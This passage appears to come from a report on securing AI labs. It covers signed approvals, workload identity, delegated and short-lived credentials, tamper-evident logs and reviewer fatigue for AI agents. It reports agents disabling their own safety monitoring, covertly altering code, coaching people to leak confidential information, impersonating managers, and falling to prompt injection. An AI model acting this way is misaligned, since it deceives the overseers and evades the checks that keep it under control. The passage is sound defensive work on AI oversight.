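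Thiergart and colleagues take a similar approach by letting researchers and AI systems experiment fairly freely in the wider isolated network, outside the enclaves. But enclaves in different places can't connect directly, and staff must carry large transfers between them on encrypted disks. They admit that no interface can remove this limitation, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. They ask for help with the problem and say that new evidence could change the requirement.

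Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which suggests that the labs take the top level, SL5, seriously. Their involvement doesn't commit either company to adopting SL5, and the contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft. As a compromise, the Task Force would prepare the buildings and chips now and leave the daily restrictions until a lab decides it needs them. This spares researchers the restrictions for now, but the lab has to decide early enough. Switching to SL5 could take six months even with everything prepared, and it wouldn't recover weights stolen in the meantime.

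## Approvals and credentials where AI agents do the work

AI agents that write code, run jobs and send messages for a lab need access to its network, so a strict login doesn't keep them out. The people around them need to know whether a person really approved what an agent is about to do, and the lab needs to know which agent is acting and for whom.

An AI agent working inside an organization can see much more than an outsider who has only public data. To fix a bug, it may have to read a team's discussions and earlier code reviews, which also show how everyone writes and what each manager usually approves. Even if the agent isn't hostile, a convincing approval is no longer proof that a person gave it once software on the network can produce one.

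### A message in the manager's style

Suppose an engineer gets a chat message approving a change to a training job, and it sounds like their manager and mentions a decision from last week's meeting. In the *IMPersona* experiment, models with access to a person's private messages often passed for that person. Outsiders rarely have such messages, but an agent in a company's chat system may have access to years of them.

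Shared knowledge fails for the same reason. The Ferrari executive stopped a caller by asking about a recommended book, because the caller couldn't look up the answer, but that question wouldn't stop an agent that can search the conversation in which the book came up.

The message may even come from the manager's real account. People commonly share their passwords with agents or run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on AI agent identity. An agent set up this way can act as the user. Even if the manager logged in securely with a hardware key, messages from the account could then come from either the manager or the agent.

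Email has older weaknesses. Temoshok and colleagues prohibit using it as a separate channel for confirming a login, because a password alone may open the mailbox and someone may intercept or redirect the message in transit.

Even a genuine instruction can leave unclear what it approves. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This is good evidence that permission for such changes must be explicit.

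### Signing the exact change

A signed approval doesn't depend on how a message sounds or what its writer knows. It could work like this:

1. The agent submits the change it wants to make, such as a few lines of code or a new access right.
2. An approval service that the agent can't modify stores the exact content and gives the request a number and an expiry time.
3. A separate device, which the agent can't control, displays the content to the approver.
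4. The approver reads it and presses a button on a hardware key, which signs the request.
5. The system that will make the change checks the signature and only then acts.

The signature covers all the details that matter:

signature = Sign(private key, SHA-256(change) ∥ target system ∥ request number ∥ expiry time)

If the agent alters one character of the change after the approval, the signature no longer matches. Naming the target system prevents an approval for a test server from working on a live one. The request number stops anyone from using the approval twice, and the expiry time stops anyone from using it months later.

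The last step, checking the signature, has to take place in the system that makes the change. If the agent checked the signature and reported the result, a fault in the agent could defeat the procedure. The system must also check that the key belongs to someone entitled to approve this kind of change, since a valid signature from an intern shouldn't be enough to grant access to the model weights.

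The key should be non-exportable and itself establish the approver's intent, as NIST requires at its highest login level. A confirmation box on the engineer's laptop wouldn't be enough, because an agent that operates the laptop might be able to click it.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature is strong evidence about the key and the content, but weaker evidence about the person:

| Claim | Does a valid signature support it? |
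|---|---|
| The registered key signed this exact change | Yes |
| The approver saw this exact change | Yes, if the separate device works correctly |
| The key's owner pressed the button | Only if nobody else has the key and its PIN |
| The approver understood the change | No |
| The approver would allow a similar change tomorrow | No |

Understanding is the hardest of these to secure. Suppose an agent submits 4,000 lines of code. At ten lines a minute, reading them would take almost seven hours, so the approver will probably read a summary. If the agent wrote the summary, the approver signs the code after judging only the agent's description of it.

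An agent's description of its work may be wrong or misleading. In simulations by Anthropic, agents covertly changed code and coached people to disclose confidential information.

A lab can reduce this problem by having ordinary software with fixed rules list the most important facts, such as which files the change touches, which permissions it adds and where data would go. It can also require agents to submit small changes, which are easier to judge. For example, an approver can understand a request to give one program access to one dataset for two hours, and can reject it if the reason makes no sense.

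### How a program proves its identity

An agent has no face or fingerprint, but cryptographic keys suit software well. Engineers call a running program a workload. A workload identity is a name that the program can prove is its own by using a key.

SPIFFE is a framework for issuing such identities. In a simplified example, when a program starts, a separate service checks which machine it is running on and which software it is. If these match the organisation's records, the service issues a certificate that links the program's name to a public key. The program then proves its identity to other systems by signing with the matching private key, much as a person does with a passkey.

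*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a NIST draft that outlines a planned project and invites public comment. It lists SPIFFE among several existing standards that might suit AI agents. The questions for comment include what would count as strong authentication for an agent, and whether an agent's identity should last for a single task or stay fixed. The project begins with agents inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so its first results should apply fairly well to a lab's own agents.

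The draft attracted more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST followed the draft with the August post and, in October, with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The project eventually aims to produce a practical guide with examples built in NIST's laboratories.

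A workload identity shows which program is running, but not what it will do next. An agent may mistake text in a document it reads for an instruction, a problem known as prompt injection. Its name, key and software stay the same, but it may now be working towards somebody else's goal. The lab therefore has to limit what even a correctly identified agent can do.

### Credentials that soon expire

The quickest way to give an agent access to a service is an API key, a long string of characters that the agent sends with each request. If the string is random, nobody can infer it from an employee's posts or habits. But NIST warns that people often leave API keys unprotected in settings files and logs. An adversary that can read those files can copy the key instead of inferring it.

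API keys also don't prove who is using them, and neither do bearer tokens, which are temporary passes that work for anyone who holds them. A safer design ties the token to a private key, and the program must show that it has the key whenever it uses the token. A token copied from a log is then useless without the key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

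Short credential lifetimes limit the damage from a leak. If a credential is valid for a year and leaks at a random moment, a thief can use it for six months on average. With a lifetime of ten minutes, the average is five minutes, and a copy found in an old log file will already have expired.

Even if a credential expires after five minutes, a thief making 100 requests a second could use it for 30,000 requests. A short lifetime also does little against an intruder who stays on the machine and can take each new credential as it arrives. A credential's permissions therefore matter as much as its lifetime.

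### Working on someone's behalf

An agent usually works for a person, but it rarely needs everything that person can reach. Delegation gives the agent part of a user's access while keeping the two identities separate. A sensible rule is

agent's access = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means that the agent gets only what appears in all three sets. Suppose Alice may read 40 datasets, the lab allows the agent to read ten of them, and the task requires two of those ten. The agent then gets access to those two. If it passes part of the work to another agent, the second agent should get access to at most the same two.

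Delegation also makes the records far more useful:

| How the agent gets access | What the log shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| It uses Alice's password | Alice deleted the dataset | Whether Alice or the agent did it |
| It has only its own identity | Agent 17 deleted the dataset | Whom it was working for |
| It has delegated access | Agent 17 deleted the dataset for Alice | Whether Alice approved this deletion |
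| It has delegated access and a signed approval | Agent 17 deleted the dataset for Alice, with a signature from her key | Whether Alice understood the request |

Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends giving every agent a distinct identity and narrow permissions. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a compromised agent with too many permissions approves payments while the audit logs look normal.

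Narrow permissions are hard to set in advance because an agent may find an unexpected way to do its task. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. They also raise the problem of combined data. If one dataset lists experiments by number and another matches the numbers to projects, an agent that can read both could tell a user about a project the user isn't allowed to know about, without breaking either dataset's rules.

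### Records the agent can't change

After something goes wrong, investigators need to know what each agent did and who allowed it. An agent's own account isn't reliable enough, so the systems that carry out its actions should write the log. The agent shouldn't have permission to edit or delete entries.

A common way to reveal tampering is to link the entries:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ∥ entryₙ)

Each value h depends on the new entry and the previous value. If someone changes entry 50 of 1,000, the values from entry 50 onwards no longer match. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the lab should regularly copy the latest value to a separate system.

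A log with clear identities also helps a lab stop a faulty agent. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends that an organisation be able to isolate a compromised agent and revoke its access, and that every recorded action be traceable unambiguously to one agent. If credentials last ten minutes, the lab can cut off an agent within that time by not renewing them. That is too slow for a very dangerous action, so the receiving system should check a list of revoked agents before allowing one.

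The US government has also asked developers to prepare for such incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including retaining evidence and securing the monitors that watch agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or security measures. It may be hard to tell from a long chat history whether an action was instructed. A signed approval for that exact action is strong evidence that it was, although the instruction may have come from an impostor.

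### When people approve without reading

If agents must ask a person before every action, the person will soon stop reading the requests. Suppose a lab runs 100 agents and each makes 30 requests a day. Reviewing all 3,000 requests at two minutes each would take 100 hours, which is a full day's work for more than twelve people. If the lab won't pay for that many reviewers, the ones it has will approve each request in a few seconds.

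The best evidence that people approve requests without checking them comes from logins. In one method, the login page and the user's phone each displayed a number, and the user was supposed to tap "approve" only if the two matched. NIST's *Change Log* records that the 2025 revision of its guidelines no longer allows this method. Temoshok and colleagues explain that it makes people more likely to approve without comparing the numbers. Attackers had exploited this by sending so many requests that some users approved one just to make them stop. If a user had a 1% chance of approving each unwanted request, the chance of approving at least one of 100 independent requests would be 63%.

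Users now have to transfer the code from one device to the other. Someone who hasn't started a login has no code to transfer, so they can't approve a login by reflex. Choosing the right number from a short list doesn't count as transferring the code, because a user who taps one of three numbers at random will be right a third of the time. The guidelines also recommend limiting how many requests a service can send to a user's phone.

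Temoshok and colleagues give no figure for how often people approved false requests. Approving an agent's work also differs from logging in. An unexpected login request is suspicious in itself, whereas nearly all requests from a working agent are legitimate, so the habit of approving may be even stronger. In its August post, NIST makes the same comparison and warns that agents that ask too often train users to click "allow" to keep the work moving. This is the judgement of security specialists rather than an experimental result, but the login attacks make it credible.

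Transferring a code would help less here, because it shows that the user is involved but not that they have read anything. A button on a hardware key has the same limit. It stops software from approving requests on its own, but people may press it without looking after a hundred requests in a morning.

NIST warns that an agent that pauses to ask a user for details might request a password and then act as the user. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, warns against using such requests for sensitive information. Hardware keys reduce this risk because the PIN that unlocks one is useless without the key.

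### Deciding what needs a signature

The objection is decisive against signing everything, but much weaker against signing a few important actions. Suppose an approver has two hours a day and needs four minutes to read a request carefully, so they can read 30 a day. If 1,000 requests arrive each day and the approver picks 30 at random, they carefully read 3% of them. If they recognise 80% of the harmful requests they read carefully, they would catch only 2.4% of all harmful requests.

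Now suppose that fixed rules send only 30 requests to the approver and let the others through within narrow limits. If the rules pick out 90% of the harmful requests, the approver catches

0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

That is 30 times as many for the same two hours of work. The result depends heavily on the rules, because nobody reads the 10% of harmful requests that the rules treat as routine, and only the agent's permissions limit the damage from those requests.

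The agent must not decide which of its own requests are important enough to need a signature. A lab could require signatures for any transfer of data outside the network and for changes to monitoring, access to model weights, the list of approved software or people's registered keys. The most dangerous of these may need a second person's signature (two-party authorization). Routine tests in an isolated environment need no signature. Limits on routine actions should also apply to daily totals, since a thousand small transfers can add up to a large one.

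Some proposals could replace dozens of approval requests with a single decision by letting a person approve a whole task at once. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a user approves an agent's planned actions in advance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a response to the NIST draft, proposes tying an agent's permissions to a person's declared intention.

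The value of approving an agent's plan depends on how precisely the plan is written. Software can easily enforce a plan to read two named datasets and write one report, and can require a new approval if the agent tries anything else. A plan to "improve the training pipeline" could cover almost any change, including one to the monitoring system. A person or an AI model would have to judge whether each action fits the plan, and if a model did so, the lab would again rely on a model's interpretation of a loose instruction.

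A lab can measure whether its approvers are reading requests by occasionally inserting harmless test requests that they ought to reject. If they approve ten out of 50, the lab is probably sending them too many requests or displaying them badly. Even if they reject all 50, the true failure rate could be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Approvers may also be more careful if they know that tests are under way.
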